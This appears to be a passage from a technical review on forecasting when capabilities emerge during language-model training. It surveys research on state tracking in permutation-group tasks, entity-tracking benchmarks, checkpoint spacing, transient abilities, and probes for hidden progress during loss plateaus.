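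The choice matters because their models have no start symbol and encode only relative positions. If the first two updates are identical, the model gives the same answer at positions 1 and 2, so it gets position 2 wrong unless the update is "do nothing". This alone reduces accuracy at position 2 to 92% on A<sub>4</sub> and 89% on the counter modulo 8. With a threshold of 95%, the frontier would be 1 in both cases, even though the counter models track the state almost perfectly up to position 100.

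Their longest S<sub>4</sub> run lasted five million training steps, or 1.28 billion sequences, with an evaluation every 5,000 steps. The frontier never passed 10 and ended at 9. Over positions 17 to 100, the model finished with 99.67% accuracy on parity and 8.28% accuracy within the right parity class, close to the 1/12 expected from guessing. It showed no sign of learning the finer quotient either, since its accuracy on the six classes never exceeded 34.1% and a model that knows only parity would score about a third by guessing. The run is censored, so it gives only a lower bound on how long the plateau can last.

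The D<sub>4</sub> runs made progress, but not in a way that anyone could extrapolate. After 600,000 steps, the frontiers of three runs stood at 20, 22 and 39. The fastest run had collapsed and recovered three times. A straight line and a logarithmic curve fit its frontier almost equally well, with typical errors of 6.302 and 6.306 positions. Extrapolating the line gives about 1.6 million steps to complete all 100 positions, while extrapolating the curve gives about 126 million. In another D<sub>4</sub> run, which lasted five million steps, the frontier reached 37 after about three million and then fell back to 21. This is some evidence against the straight line, though it comes from a different run.

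Zhang and Li trained three 12-layer transformers on S<sub>5</sub> for 74,219 steps, evaluating them every 1,000. None reached exact tracking, and the only partial solution any of them learned was parity. Near the end of one run, exact accuracy rose from the 1.7% expected from parity alone to 2.9%, as the model began to favour the correct state without settling into any set of classes finer than parity. It may have been starting to leave the parity plateau when the run ended. A different saved 12-layer model reached 90.5% on S<sub>5</sub>, so twelve layers can be enough to get much further.

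Five four-layer transformers also ended on the parity plateau. Zhang and Li evaluated these every 50 steps to avoid missing short stages. Only two of the five had settled on the plateau by step 20,000, so the time taken to reach even a partial solution varied widely between seeds. None of the 21 runs of Mamba-2, a state-space model, on D<sub>4</sub>, A<sub>4</sub> and S<sub>4</sub> reached 90% exact accuracy either, and many ended near class accuracy divided by *f*.

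### Recurrent networks that moved on

Zhang and Li compared the four-layer transformers with two-layer recurrent networks that had about as many parameters. These were LSTMs and GRUs, which use learned gates to control what stays in the hidden state. Many of the recurrent networks moved through several partial solutions in turn.

To identify these stages, Zhang and Li looked at the models' mistakes. For each wrong answer they computed the permutation that separates the predicted state from the true one. If a model tracks the cosets of H and guesses evenly within them, this permutation always belongs to H, and each member of H other than the identity comes up equally often. They compared the mistakes with this pattern for all 156 subgroups of S<sub>5</sub>. A stage had to meet three criteria:

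- The mistakes match the pattern for the best-fitting subgroup to within 0.15, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).
- Exact accuracy is within 15% of 1/|H|.
- Both conditions hold for at least 300 training steps.

They evaluated the LSTMs every 50 steps and the GRUs every 100. For the 12-layer transformers, which they evaluated every 1,000 steps, a stage had to last 3,000 steps. They chose the thresholds during exploratory analysis, not in advance. The best-fitting subgroup was still clear, because in the stages found in the S<sub>5</sub> LSTMs, every other subgroup was at least 0.5 away from the observed mistakes.

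| Run on S<sub>5</sub> | States left in each class, stage by stage | Final exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, seed 42 | 60 → 12 → 3 | 99.7% |
| GRU, seed 43 | 60 → 12 → 3 | 99.96% |
| GRU, seed 44 | 60 → 12 → 3 | 33.2% |
| LSTM, seed 42 | 60 → 10 → 2 | 50.0% |
| LSTM, seed 43 | 24 → 6 → 2 | 100% |
| LSTM, seed 44 | 60 → 4 | 48.7% |

The GRUs first learned parity, which leaves 60 possible states. They then also followed one object, which leaves 12, and then a second, which leaves three. Two of them tracked the full state within the 16,000 training steps, while the third was still at the three-state stage when training ended. The LSTM with seed 43 had no parity stage, so an alarm triggered by a parity plateau would have missed that run. It followed one object, then two, then three, and tracked all five by step 3,850.

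Apart from the parity stages, none of the stages in the table corresponds to a normal subgroup, so they suit a network that reads one update at a time but not one that merges spans. Zhang and Li found no such stages in standard transformers, including in 7,430 evaluations of the four-layer models on S<sub>5</sub>. But when they fed the output at each position back into the next, one transformer on S<sub>4</sub> passed through such a stage, and did so again when rerun with the same seed, though runs with two other seeds did not.

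The recurrent networks carry the coset forward as a state. In six networks trained on A<sub>5</sub>, Zhang and Li copied just three or seven directions of the hidden state from one sequence into the hidden state for another. Over the next 50 updates, 90% to 99.9% of predictions followed the coset of the first sequence. These networks had therefore learned to track a coarser state before they could track the full one.

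Coarse logging can hide these stages. In LSTMs trained on D<sub>4</sub>, A<sub>4</sub> and S<sub>4</sub>, 15 of 18 runs passed through a stage in which they tracked only the abelianization class. Half of these stages lasted 200 steps or less. The main training logs recorded only one evaluation every 1,000 steps and missed nine of the 15 stages completely, so those runs would have seemed to go straight to exact tracking. Models can also lose a capability during training. One LSTM trained on A<sub>5</sub> reached about 99% accuracy but ended the run at 9%.

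### Can anything in the log tell a pause from a dead end?

Plateau heights are predictable before training starts. Excluding the trivial subgroup and S<sub>5</sub> itself, the subgroups of S<sub>5</sub> come in only 11 sizes, so a model that tracks cosets can settle at only 11 intermediate accuracies. The height shows what the model still can't distinguish, but it doesn't show how long the model will take to learn it.

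*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) separates the height of the loss plateau from its duration in a simpler task, where each input has *K* possible answers and an extra symbol shows which one is right. Models first ignored the symbol, and their loss settled at log *K*, just as a model that tracks only the abelianization class has a loss of log *f*. The plateau's length depended on the size of the dataset rather than on *K*. With 10,000 examples it lasted about 1,600 steps whether *K* was 5 or 36, and with 20,000 examples it lasted about 3,950. This rule doesn't apply directly to Zhang and Li's experiments, because they drew new random sequences throughout training instead of using a fixed dataset.

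The order in which a model learns partial solutions is also hard to derive from theory. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sequential Group Composition* that two-layer networks with very small initial weights learn a group's *irreducible representations* one at a time, in an order determined by how the inputs are encoded. These representations are the elementary components of the group's structure, comparable to the frequencies in a sound. Zhang and Li built a task in which this theory gives two components the same priority, then trained three four-layer transformers on it. All three learned one component almost perfectly and only the parity part of the other. This doesn't refute the theorem, which covers neither transformers like these nor ties, but it means that a forecaster can't use the theory's priority score alone to predict what a transformer will learn.

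**Coset stage.** A run's current stage isn't enough to tell whether it will continue. Three GRUs went through the same stages on S<sub>5</sub>, but only two reached exact tracking. Three others, trained at a higher learning rate, stayed on the parity plateau that the first three had all left. Moving from one stage to the next is better evidence than the stage itself that a run is still learning, but six runs are far too few to estimate how often a given stage leads to exact tracking.

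**Exact frontier.** In transformers, the frontier can advance while accuracy at later positions stays at 1/*f*, so it can show progress during a plateau. A frontier that has not moved for millions of steps, as on S<sub>4</sub>, is a reason to expect no change soon. An advancing frontier is harder to interpret, since those on D<sub>4</sub> slowed down and went backwards. In some recurrent networks, the frontier may move too quickly to provide a useful warning. In one simple type, each new stage spread across all positions within three evaluations in all 16 cases that Zhang and Li measured.

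**Gradient cancellation.** A model may stay on a plateau because the gradients from its training examples cancel. Suppose two states belong to the same class and the model can't tell them apart. An example whose answer is the first state pushes the weights one way, and an example whose answer is the second pushes them the opposite way. These gradients cancel when averaged over a batch, so the model learns nothing about the difference. Zhang and Li measured this by dividing the length of the summed gradients by the sum of their individual lengths, which gives 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. At position 40, the ratio was between 0.8% and 3.3% in nine transformers on A<sub>4</sub>, SL(2,3) and S<sub>4</sub>.

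Accuracy does not show whether the gradients from different examples cancel, because a model that guesses evenly can still have a large total gradient. One example is a model with a single weight θ and output θ*x*, where *x* is 1 or −1 and the label is the sign of *x*. When θ is 0, the model gives both answers equal probability for every input, but both kinds of example push θ upward, so the model leaves its plateau at once.

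A few measurements suggest that cancellation may be weaker in runs that are still improving. Zhang and Li compared the average push at a late position with the push near the frontier. In 20 cases where late accuracy was close to 1/*f*, the late push was 0.1% to 1.5% as strong as the push near the frontier. In a follow-up that chose positions differently, the ratio was 114% for a run on the symmetries of a 15-sided polygon that was still improving. Among three runs on a different group, which has eight elements, the ratio was 2.8% for the run whose progress was accelerating and about 0.1% for the others. But the polygon run failed the follow-up's criteria for a settled plateau, so the gradient may only have confirmed what accuracy already showed. These measurements come from saved models. Zhang and Li did not log cancellation through training, so it is unknown whether cancellation weakens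 before a model leaves a plateau, or how long before.

The choice of training inputs had a clearer effect than any of these signals. On D<sub>4</sub>, three-layer transformers trained only on quarter-turns and one reflection reached exact tracking in all three planned runs, after 25,000 to 45,000 steps. With these two updates, a model can work out the full state from whether three counts are odd or even, including a count of only the quarter-turns at even positions. This shortcut no longer works when a third update, "do nothing", is added. In three runs with this update, the frontier was between 23 and 26 after 150,000 steps, and accuracy beyond it remained near 1/2. A forecaster might therefore learn more from checking whether the inputs allow such a shortcut than from the plateau itself, although training may not find a shortcut even when one exists.

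Zhang and Li also tried to move a model off its plateau by changing its gradients. They started from a D<sub>4</sub> transformer with a frontier of 14 and altered the backward pass for 10,000 steps, so that examples with opposing answers would no longer cancel in the same way. They then trained it normally for another 5,000 steps. The frontier ended at 13, as it did in the control runs. In a second experiment, they pushed the weights toward those that the same run had reached 50,000 steps later. Accuracy just beyond the frontier improved, more so with a stronger push, and remained higher after normal training resumed. The frontier still did not advance. The experiments do not settle whether cancellation keeps models on the plateau or only occurs alongside it, because the first change may have been the wrong kind and the second may have been too weak or too short. The second experiment also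 relied on weights from later in the run, which a forecaster would not have.

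## State tracking in models trained on ordinary text

The models in the previous two sections were trained on long sequences of group elements, and experimenters could evaluate them as often as every 50 steps. In ordinary text, only some stories, programs and instructions require state tracking. Researchers have measured how well models trained on such text can follow moving objects once training is finished, and their estimates of how large a model must be to do this differ by more than a factor of ten. Nobody appears to have tested the ability at successive checkpoints during training, so the step at which it develops is unknown.

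### Boxes and stories

*Entity tracking* is the kind of state tracking readers do when they follow where things are and what has happened to them. Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced a widely used test of it in 2023. A text lists the contents of several boxes and describes operations such as "Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4", and the model must then say what one box contains.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, summarize the early results. Models trained purely on text failed the boxes task even with 175 billion parameters, and the first to succeed was GPT-3.5, which was trained heavily on code. A 2024 follow-up found robust tracking in open models with 13 billion parameters trained on 500 billion extra tokens of code, and in those with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens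 of code.

Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the test favoured code, because it reads more like a program than a story. They replaced the boxes with short stories about someone tidying a room, at five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. In one story, Emma puts a wallet into a bag, moves the wallet to a box and glances out of the window. The model passes if it gives a higher probability to a continuation in which she later picks up the wallet from the box than to one in which she picks it up from the bag. Guessing would score 50%.

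The study tested eight sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and four sizes of OLMo 2, another openly published family. Forty-eight people also took the test, with 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. On the two-choice version, people averaged 79.3%, falling from 89.0% at the simplest level to 76.0% at the fourth, the hardest they attempted. Pythia's accuracy rose with every increase in size, from 53.5% to 89.6%, and reached the human level at 410 million parameters. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were close to perfect at every level. Replacing the objects with invented words or with unlikely ones, such as volcanoes, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were not just relying on common associations, such as keys being in boxes.

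Performance rises steadily with model size, without a jump, and passes the average for people working under time pressure at 410 million parameters. Drożdż and Heilbron evaluated only finished models, although Pythia and OLMo 2 both publish their checkpoints, so their result describes emergence across model sizes rather than during training. For the 410-million-parameter model, it shows only that the ability appeared at some point in 143,000 training steps.

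The stories also require less state tracking than the word problem. In the printed examples, the last sentence that names an object also names its final location, so a model can answer by finding that sentence. In some of them, the wrong continuation takes the object from a place the story never mentioned, so a model that merely prefers places already mentioned would favour the right answer. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can compose a series of updates.

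### Looking up the answer

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside models during the boxes task in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They used texts that describe seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with words such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained probes on the activations at that final "the", mainly in CodeLlama-13B, a model specialized for code.

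One set of probes predicted which of the seven boxes each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. Their accuracy should have been high if the model updated a record of all seven boxes as it read. A second set predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question, and was right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model therefore seems to gather the relevant information once the question has named a box.

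The model doesn't appear to apply the operations one after another across its layers either. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but Tang and colleagues found no consistent sign of this. The permutation models of Li and colleagues, by contrast, cover longer spans of updates with each layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording explains the difference, because their texts name every object that is moved and a model can search for the name.

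For an operation such as "Put the watch into Box 1", the search is a chain of attention heads:

1. In the early layers, heads at "Box 1" in that sentence record the position of the watch.
2. Heads at "Box 1" in the question find the earlier mention and copy the position.
3. Heads at the last word pick the position up from the question.
4. Heads in later layers attend to that position and raise the probability of "watch".

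The model handles removal differently, by marking the removed object with a tag that suppresses it as an answer, whichever box the question is about. This would cause errors if, say, someone took a jar out of Box 2 and it later ended up in Box 1. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict several kinds of error, confirmed them in the models' answers, and partly fixed the problem by cancelling the tag.

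A forecaster looking for a precursor of this ability would have to log the lookup heads. A probe for the state of all the boxes would be a poor choice, because its score stays near the floor even in a model that answers well.

### Four kinds of update

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) helps explain how a model can follow a wallet but lose track of swaps. It sorts updates into four levels by how a program would write them, and tests models on all four with a benchmark called StateBench.

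| Level | Example | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | let x = 4, which never changes | find the only assignment |
| Aperiodic | x = 4, and later x = 2 | find the latest assignment |
| Soluble | x = x + 5 | combine all the changes to x |
| General finite | swap x and y | follow values from one variable to another |

The levels come from the algebra of the updates, which form a *monoid*. A monoid is like a group, except that some updates may be impossible to undo. It is aperiodic if repeating any update *x* eventually has no further effect, so that *x*<sup>*n*</sup> = *x*<sup>*n*+1</sup> for some *n*. For example, setting a variable to 2 a second time changes nothing, whereas a second swap undoes the first. Parity and the word problems on solvable groups are at the solvable level, and the word problem on S<sub>5</sub> is at the hardest level.

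Moving a wallet to a named drawer overwrites its old location, so the tidying stories are at the aperiodic level. Swaps are harder, even in plain English. Rezaee and colleagues described three people swapping what they held and had Llama 3 70B answer without writing out intermediate steps. It answered perfectly after one swap, but scored 58% after two and 38% after three, where guessing gives 33%. Llama 3.3, which was nearly perfect on the stories, is a later model of the same size, so the contrast is suggestive, though the prompts also differed.

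StateBench makes the comparison properly by deriving all four versions of a problem from the same sequence, which keeps the number of variables and the positions of the assignments constant. Problems have from 8 to 64,000 assignments, and the model chooses among five possible final states. The pretrained models were Olmo 3 and a hybrid of it with recurrent layers, each with 7 billion parameters, and several smaller models trained on the same data. Almost all did well when variables never changed. At the aperiodic level, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90%, and accuracy fell on longer sequences. On general finite problems, all of these models were at chance at every length. One printed example of such a problem has eight assignments, including just two swaps.

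Four current commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did better. They had to write out the final state instead of choosing it, and they did well on the two easier levels. On soluble and general finite problems, they fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The Olmo 3 run probably contains a learning event that forecasters could date at the aperiodic level, but none for swaps. It could serve as a negative run for swaps, though a censored one, since the model might have learned them with more training.

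StateBench also gives a possible reason why code helps. It measures a problem's *sensitivity*, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final result. Median sensitivity is 0.08 at the two easier levels and about 0.75 at the two harder ones. Real Python functions from a code-understanding benchmark cluster at both extremes, so code contains problems of the harder kind. We don't yet know whether a model needs such problems in its training data to follow a story, because Pythia and OLMo 2 were also trained on code.

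**Prompt format.** Each StateBench problem comes in six wordings, including program code, instructions for filling in a spreadsheet, and "magic numbers" scattered through unrelated prose. On variables that never change, small models were close to perfect with magic numbers and close to chance when the same sequences described spreadsheet cells. The 7-billion-parameter models also handled longer sequences in the magic-number format. A single checkpoint can therefore pass or fail the same problem depending on the wording, so an emergence time means little unless the wording, depth and pass mark are all fixed. The scores for pretrained models above are the best of the six formats. Scoring a training run the same way would give the earliest possible emergence time.

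### What public checkpoints can date

Outside researchers can tell only that an ability appeared between two saved checkpoints, and the spacing between checkpoints varies widely. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports 154 public checkpoints for each Pythia model: the untrained network, ten more up to step 512, then one every 1,000 steps. It also reports the spacing for SmolLM3, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports it for two other models.

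| Model | Gap between public checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia | about 2 billion tokens (1,000 steps) |
| OLMo-3-7B | about 4 billion tokens |
| SmolLM3 | about 94 billion tokens (40,000 steps) |
| Apertus-8B | about 210 billion tokens |

Researchers often examine only some of the checkpoints, which widens the gaps between measurements. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) followed several behaviours through six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, including withholding a label when every label in the prompt occurs only once. The model wrongly supplied a label on 60% to 73% of such prompts at the first three checkpoints and on 3% to 17% at the last three. The change happened between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the error rate was already 17% at the first checkpoint examined, after 42 billion tokens, so the behaviour had appeared by then, but it is unclear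 exactly when.

These gaps between checkpoints are too wide for measuring lead times. Even in Pythia, a signal that appeared 300 steps before the event would usually show up at the same checkpoint as the event. Most public models are also single runs, so they can't show how results vary between seeds. However, researchers have compared copying ability across several Pythia seeds and used public checkpoints to find when induction appears.

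Testing the saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M could show roughly when in training it learns to track entities. Drożdż and Heilbron used 550 trials per model, so testing all 154 checkpoints would take about 85,000 short trials. At an accuracy near 80%, the standard error on 550 trials is about 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a rise from chance to the human level.

### The order in which skills arrive

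In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic attempt to find when skills appear in public checkpoints. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural, translating a word or naming a capital city, and chained some of them into 38 composite tasks, for example turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each over at most the first trillion tokens. They describe the checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens apart, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

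In their plot of the order, a skill counts as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy reaches 50%, while their main tables use 80%. With either pass mark, skills emerged at different times in different models but in much the same order. Copying came first, followed by simple string operations, then fact extraction and working out what a pronoun refers to, with multistep arithmetic near the end. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 when the orders are identical, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models with the 80% pass mark and 0.86 over 36 pairs with the 50% pass mark. The average dropped to 0.53 when the pass mark was half of each model's own best score, which supports Howe's case for absolute pass marks.

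A stable order could help a forecaster who has watched earlier models, because the arrival of one skill would suggest which comes next, though not how many steps remain. The forecaster still can't assume that a component will pass its test before the skill built from it. Composite tasks emerged no earlier than either of their parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in three.

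Liu, Sun and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of composite tasks from the model's internal activations. For each task, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over prompts that the model answered correctly. The result is a *function vector*, a kind of fingerprint of the task. They then left out one composite task and predicted its accuracy at step *t* as a weighted sum of the accuracies of the other tasks:

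predicted accuracy(*t*) = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub> × accuracy<sub>j</sub>(*t*)

The weights come from kernel ridge regression. They depend on how close the function vectors are to one another and stay the same throughout training. If the function vector for translating and capitalizing a word is close to the one for translation alone, the predicted curve for the combined task will look much like the curve for translation.

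Over 26 composite tasks, the average R<sup>2</sup> was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. Because this R<sup>2</sup> is a squared correlation, it can be high for a curve with the right shape but the wrong height, and the height affects when the curve crosses the pass mark. The average error in accuracy ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. When Liu, Sun and colleagues used only simple tasks as the basis, R<sup>2</sup> for OLMo-2 13B rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error more than doubled, from 10 points to 24. They also left out tasks whose accuracy hardly changed, mostly ones that required reversing a word and stayed at zero, so these results don't show whether the method can recognize a skill that a model never learns.

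The method estimates an unmeasured curve, but it doesn't forecast, because the prediction for step *t* needs the other tasks' scores at step *t*. It also needs a function vector for the missing task, which exists only once a model can answer some of that task's prompts correctly. Forecasting would require extrapolating the other curves and obtaining the vector from elsewhere, perhaps from an earlier model.

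No task in the published lists follows objects through swaps or moves. The closest is three-step arithmetic, such as "Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4", where the model keeps a running total. That task has only 20 prompts, so the sampling error at 50% accuracy is about 11 percentage points. The checkpoint at which a model first passes therefore depends partly on luck. The plots include a task labelled "coref_tracking_query", but the lists contain no example of it.

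### Abilities that appear and then vanish

A model can lose an ability after it emerges. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar trained a transformer with 11.5 million parameters on simple children's stories, using five seeds, and tested it on word associations and eight structural abilities. Most of the word associations emerged at reproducible times. Three of the structural abilities peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in all five seeds.

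| Ability | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuing after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Ordering adjectives | 89% | 64% |

In two further runs, Li and Sreedhar traced the loss of sentence endings mainly to the first three layers. Patching activations in those layers raised accuracy by 38 percentage points in one run and 23 in the other, though the second result is statistically weak. The most important attention head differed between the runs. None of the three abilities is state tracking, and Li and Sreedhar present the work as a source of hypotheses from one small model.

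Such a collapse may not show up in the training loss. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, models trained on synthetic data first learned to use examples in the prompt, then lost this ability and relied on information stored in their weights, while the loss kept falling throughout.

State tracking can also vanish, as it did in one of the recurrent networks trained on A<sub>5</sub>. Later stages of training can weaken it too. Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities of the two continuations in the tidying stories and found that OLMo 2 1B's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.0% after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

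A run may therefore have at least two dates worth forecasting: the first step at which the model passes and the step after which it never fails again. With a pass mark of 70%, all three abilities in the table would have the first date but not the second. The second date also can't be known until training ends. A workable compromise is to require the model to keep passing for a fixed number of steps, long enough to outlast a brief peak, and to continue testing after that. If evaluations are closely spaced, two consecutive passes would not be enough, because the model could pass twice with an ability that lasted only a few hundred steps.

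## Intermediate results that models learn before the loss falls

A model may learn to compute part of an answer long before it can give the whole answer. If a probe can detect that part while the loss is still flat, the probe could help forecast the capability. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such intermediate results in ten tasks with well-known algorithms. None is a permutation problem, but binary addition involves a simple state, the carry, which can change with each new digit.

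### Ten tasks and 18,544 runs

The other tasks were binary multiplication, a two-stage majority vote, five graph problems, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, and choosing as many non-overlapping activities as possible. Naidu and colleagues trained between 1,316 and 3,565 models on each task, 18,544 in all. Each run had a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, mostly between 10<sup>9</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup>, and went through its data at most once. For each budget, they tried many model sizes, batch sizes and learning rates and kept the model with the lowest loss. On six of the tasks, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly as the budget grew, then dropped sharply. They found the same pattern within single runs.

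They then trained linear probes at every layer and sequence position, using 10,000 examples the model had not seen. At each position they kept the probe from the best layer and tested it on another 1,000 examples. They repeated this on models with random weights as a baseline, because even an untrained network passes on some information about its input. A probe has to beat this baseline to show that training added anything.

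### Why knowing the carry need not lower the loss

The models receive both numbers with the lowest digit first and write the sum in the same order. Here is 11 + 3 = 14 in binary:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Second number | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Carry coming in | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In binary addition, an answer bit is 1 if an odd number of the three bits above it (the carry and one bit from each number) are 1. Suppose a model has computed that the carry into position 3 is 1 and has found the first number's bit, but hasn't yet learned to fetch the second number's bit. The missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the answer is too. The model's loss at this position is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the same as for guessing at random. The loss falls only when the model has all three bits and can combine them.

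Naidu and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, calling the tasks "all-or-nothing", but they did not test it separately. Averaging the loss across answer bits may also hide some progress. A 16-bit sum has 17 answer bits, so a model that learns one of them and guesses the rest lowers its average loss by only 6%. Logging the loss at each position, as for permutations, would show this progress.

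The carry is much easier to track than five objects being swapped. Two 1s set it to 1, two 0s set it to 0, and unequal bits leave it unchanged, so it belongs to the aperiodic level of StateBench, where a model only has to find the latest update that matters. The format also makes the task easier, because the model's context includes the answer bits before the one it is predicting. When the two input bits at a position differ, the outgoing carry is the opposite of the answer bit. In position 4, the input bits are 1 and 0 and the answer bit is 1, so the outgoing carry is 0. A model can therefore find any carry from three bits in its context, and a readable carry at digit 60 is not evidence that it has composed 60 updates.

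### What the probes could read, and when

Naidu and colleagues call a feature *quiet* if probes can read it before the loss drops, and *loud* if it becomes readable during or after the drop.

| Task | Quiet | Loud |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and multiplication | the carry | |
| Breadth-first search of a graph | the queue of points still to visit | the neighbours of the current point |
| Largest-sum stretch | whether the previous number is negative | the largest sum of any stretch ending here |
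| Choosing activities | | the start time that goes with a finish time |

They also probed for the first number's next bit in addition and multiplication. This bit appears among the quiet features within single runs but also in their plots of loud features, so its timing is less clear than the carry's.

The feature most like deep state tracking was loud, meaning that models learned it as the loss fell. This feature is the largest sum of a stretch ending at the current number, a running value that changes with each new number. The probes looked for it while the model was still reading the input, before it wrote any output. The feature that appeared early was whether the previous number was negative, which only requires looking back one position. This is evidence from only one task, but it suggests that probes may be able to read the easy parts of a computation well before they can read the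 state itself.

Features became readable at early positions first in the addition, multiplication and largest-sum tasks, just as accuracy rises at early positions first in permutation models. For breadth-first search, features became readable at late positions first in the comparison across budgets, possibly because few points are left in the queue near the end.

### Removing a feature from a trained model

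To find out whether the models use what the probes read, Naidu and colleagues removed each binary feature. A probe computes a score *w*·*x* + *b* from the activations *x*, and a score of 0 means that it considers both values of the feature equally likely. They replaced *x* with the nearest point at which the score is 0:

*x*\* = *x* − ((*w*·*x* + *b*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

They did this at every position and compared the result with removing a random direction.

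| Task and input size | Feature removed | Change in accuracy relative to a random direction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | first number's next bit | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | first number's next bit | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | first number's next bit | −6.4 |
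| Multiplication, 16 bits | carry | −20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | first number's next bit | −0.05 |
| Largest-sum stretch, 64 numbers | whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | queue | −43.6 |

Removing the carry clearly lowers accuracy. The drop grows from 41 to 75 points as sums get longer, but longer sums offer more chances to fail, so the growth doesn't mean that models rely on the carry more in them. Accuracy here seems to count only sums with every bit right, since a model that got just 59% of individual bits right would have a far higher loss than the 0.03 measured after the removal at 16 bits. If errors at different digits were independent, the three results would correspond to error rates of about 3%, 2% and 2% per digit. These low rates suggest that the models can usually recover the carry from other directions or in later layers,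 so the paper's phrase "causally necessary" is too strong for this one direction.

Removing the first number's next bit had no effect at 16 bits, ruined the model at 32 and did modest harm at 64. The bit is part of the input, so a model can fetch it again in a later layer, and trained models may differ in whether they do. A readable feature can therefore matter in one training run but not in another.

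A more basic limit of this test for forecasting is that Naidu and colleagues removed the carry from addition models that already solved the task perfectly. The result shows that a finished model uses that direction, but it doesn't show that learning the carry earlier caused the loss to drop.

Changing a component during training is a better test of whether it controls when the loss falls. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, did this with a one-layer transformer that adds neighbouring numbers in a list modulo 17. Each output depends on at most two inputs, so they measured the share of attention that went to those inputs. That share rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. Multiplying this attention by 10 from the start made the model learn the task sooner, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made it take much longer. Starting with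 already trained attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) almost removed the plateau, but starting with an already trained feedforward network did not. Learning where to attend therefore helps determine when the loss falls in this small model, but nobody has shown the same for learning the carry.

### How training makes progress while the loss is flat

It is not obvious why training would teach a model the carry if knowing it doesn't lower the loss. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives one answer for a simpler problem, *sparse parity*. The input is a string of *n* random bits, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of *k* of them. The network must learn which *k* bits count. With 30 bits and four that count, there are 27,405 possible sets, and a guess with three of the four right predicts the label no better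 than chance.

Many kinds of network nonetheless learned the task, usually after a long plateau and a sudden drop in error. This timing is evidence against a random search for the right set. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any particular later one, but in a million trials no network succeeded near the start.

Barak and colleagues found that the gradient already distinguishes the relevant bits at the start of training. In a simplified case with one artificial neuron and equal starting weights, the average gradient on the weight of bit *i* depends on how strongly the label times bit *i* correlates with a majority vote over all the input bits. Suppose the label is the product of four bits. If bit *i* is one of them, multiplying the label by it leaves a product of three bits. Otherwise, the result is a product of five. A majority vote correlates more strongly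 with products of three bits than of five, so the weights of the relevant bits get a slightly larger gradient. Barak and colleagues call this difference a *Fourier gap*.

In any one batch, noise can swamp the difference. But a steady push adds up in proportion to the number of steps *t*, while random pushes partly cancel and grow only as √*t*. The right weights gradually pull ahead of the others, and the loss improves visibly once they are larger than all the rest. To follow this, Barak and colleagues recorded the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

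ρ = max<sub>i</sub> |w<sub>i</sub>(*t*) − w<sub>i</sub>(0)|

This number grew while the loss was flat, and it grew differently when they trained on random labels. They also proved that, for an idealized network with *k* of at least 3, the share of training time spent at an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the input gets longer. An alarm that waits for accuracy to improve would then give almost no warning. However, some very wide networks improved steadily from the beginning, without a plateau.

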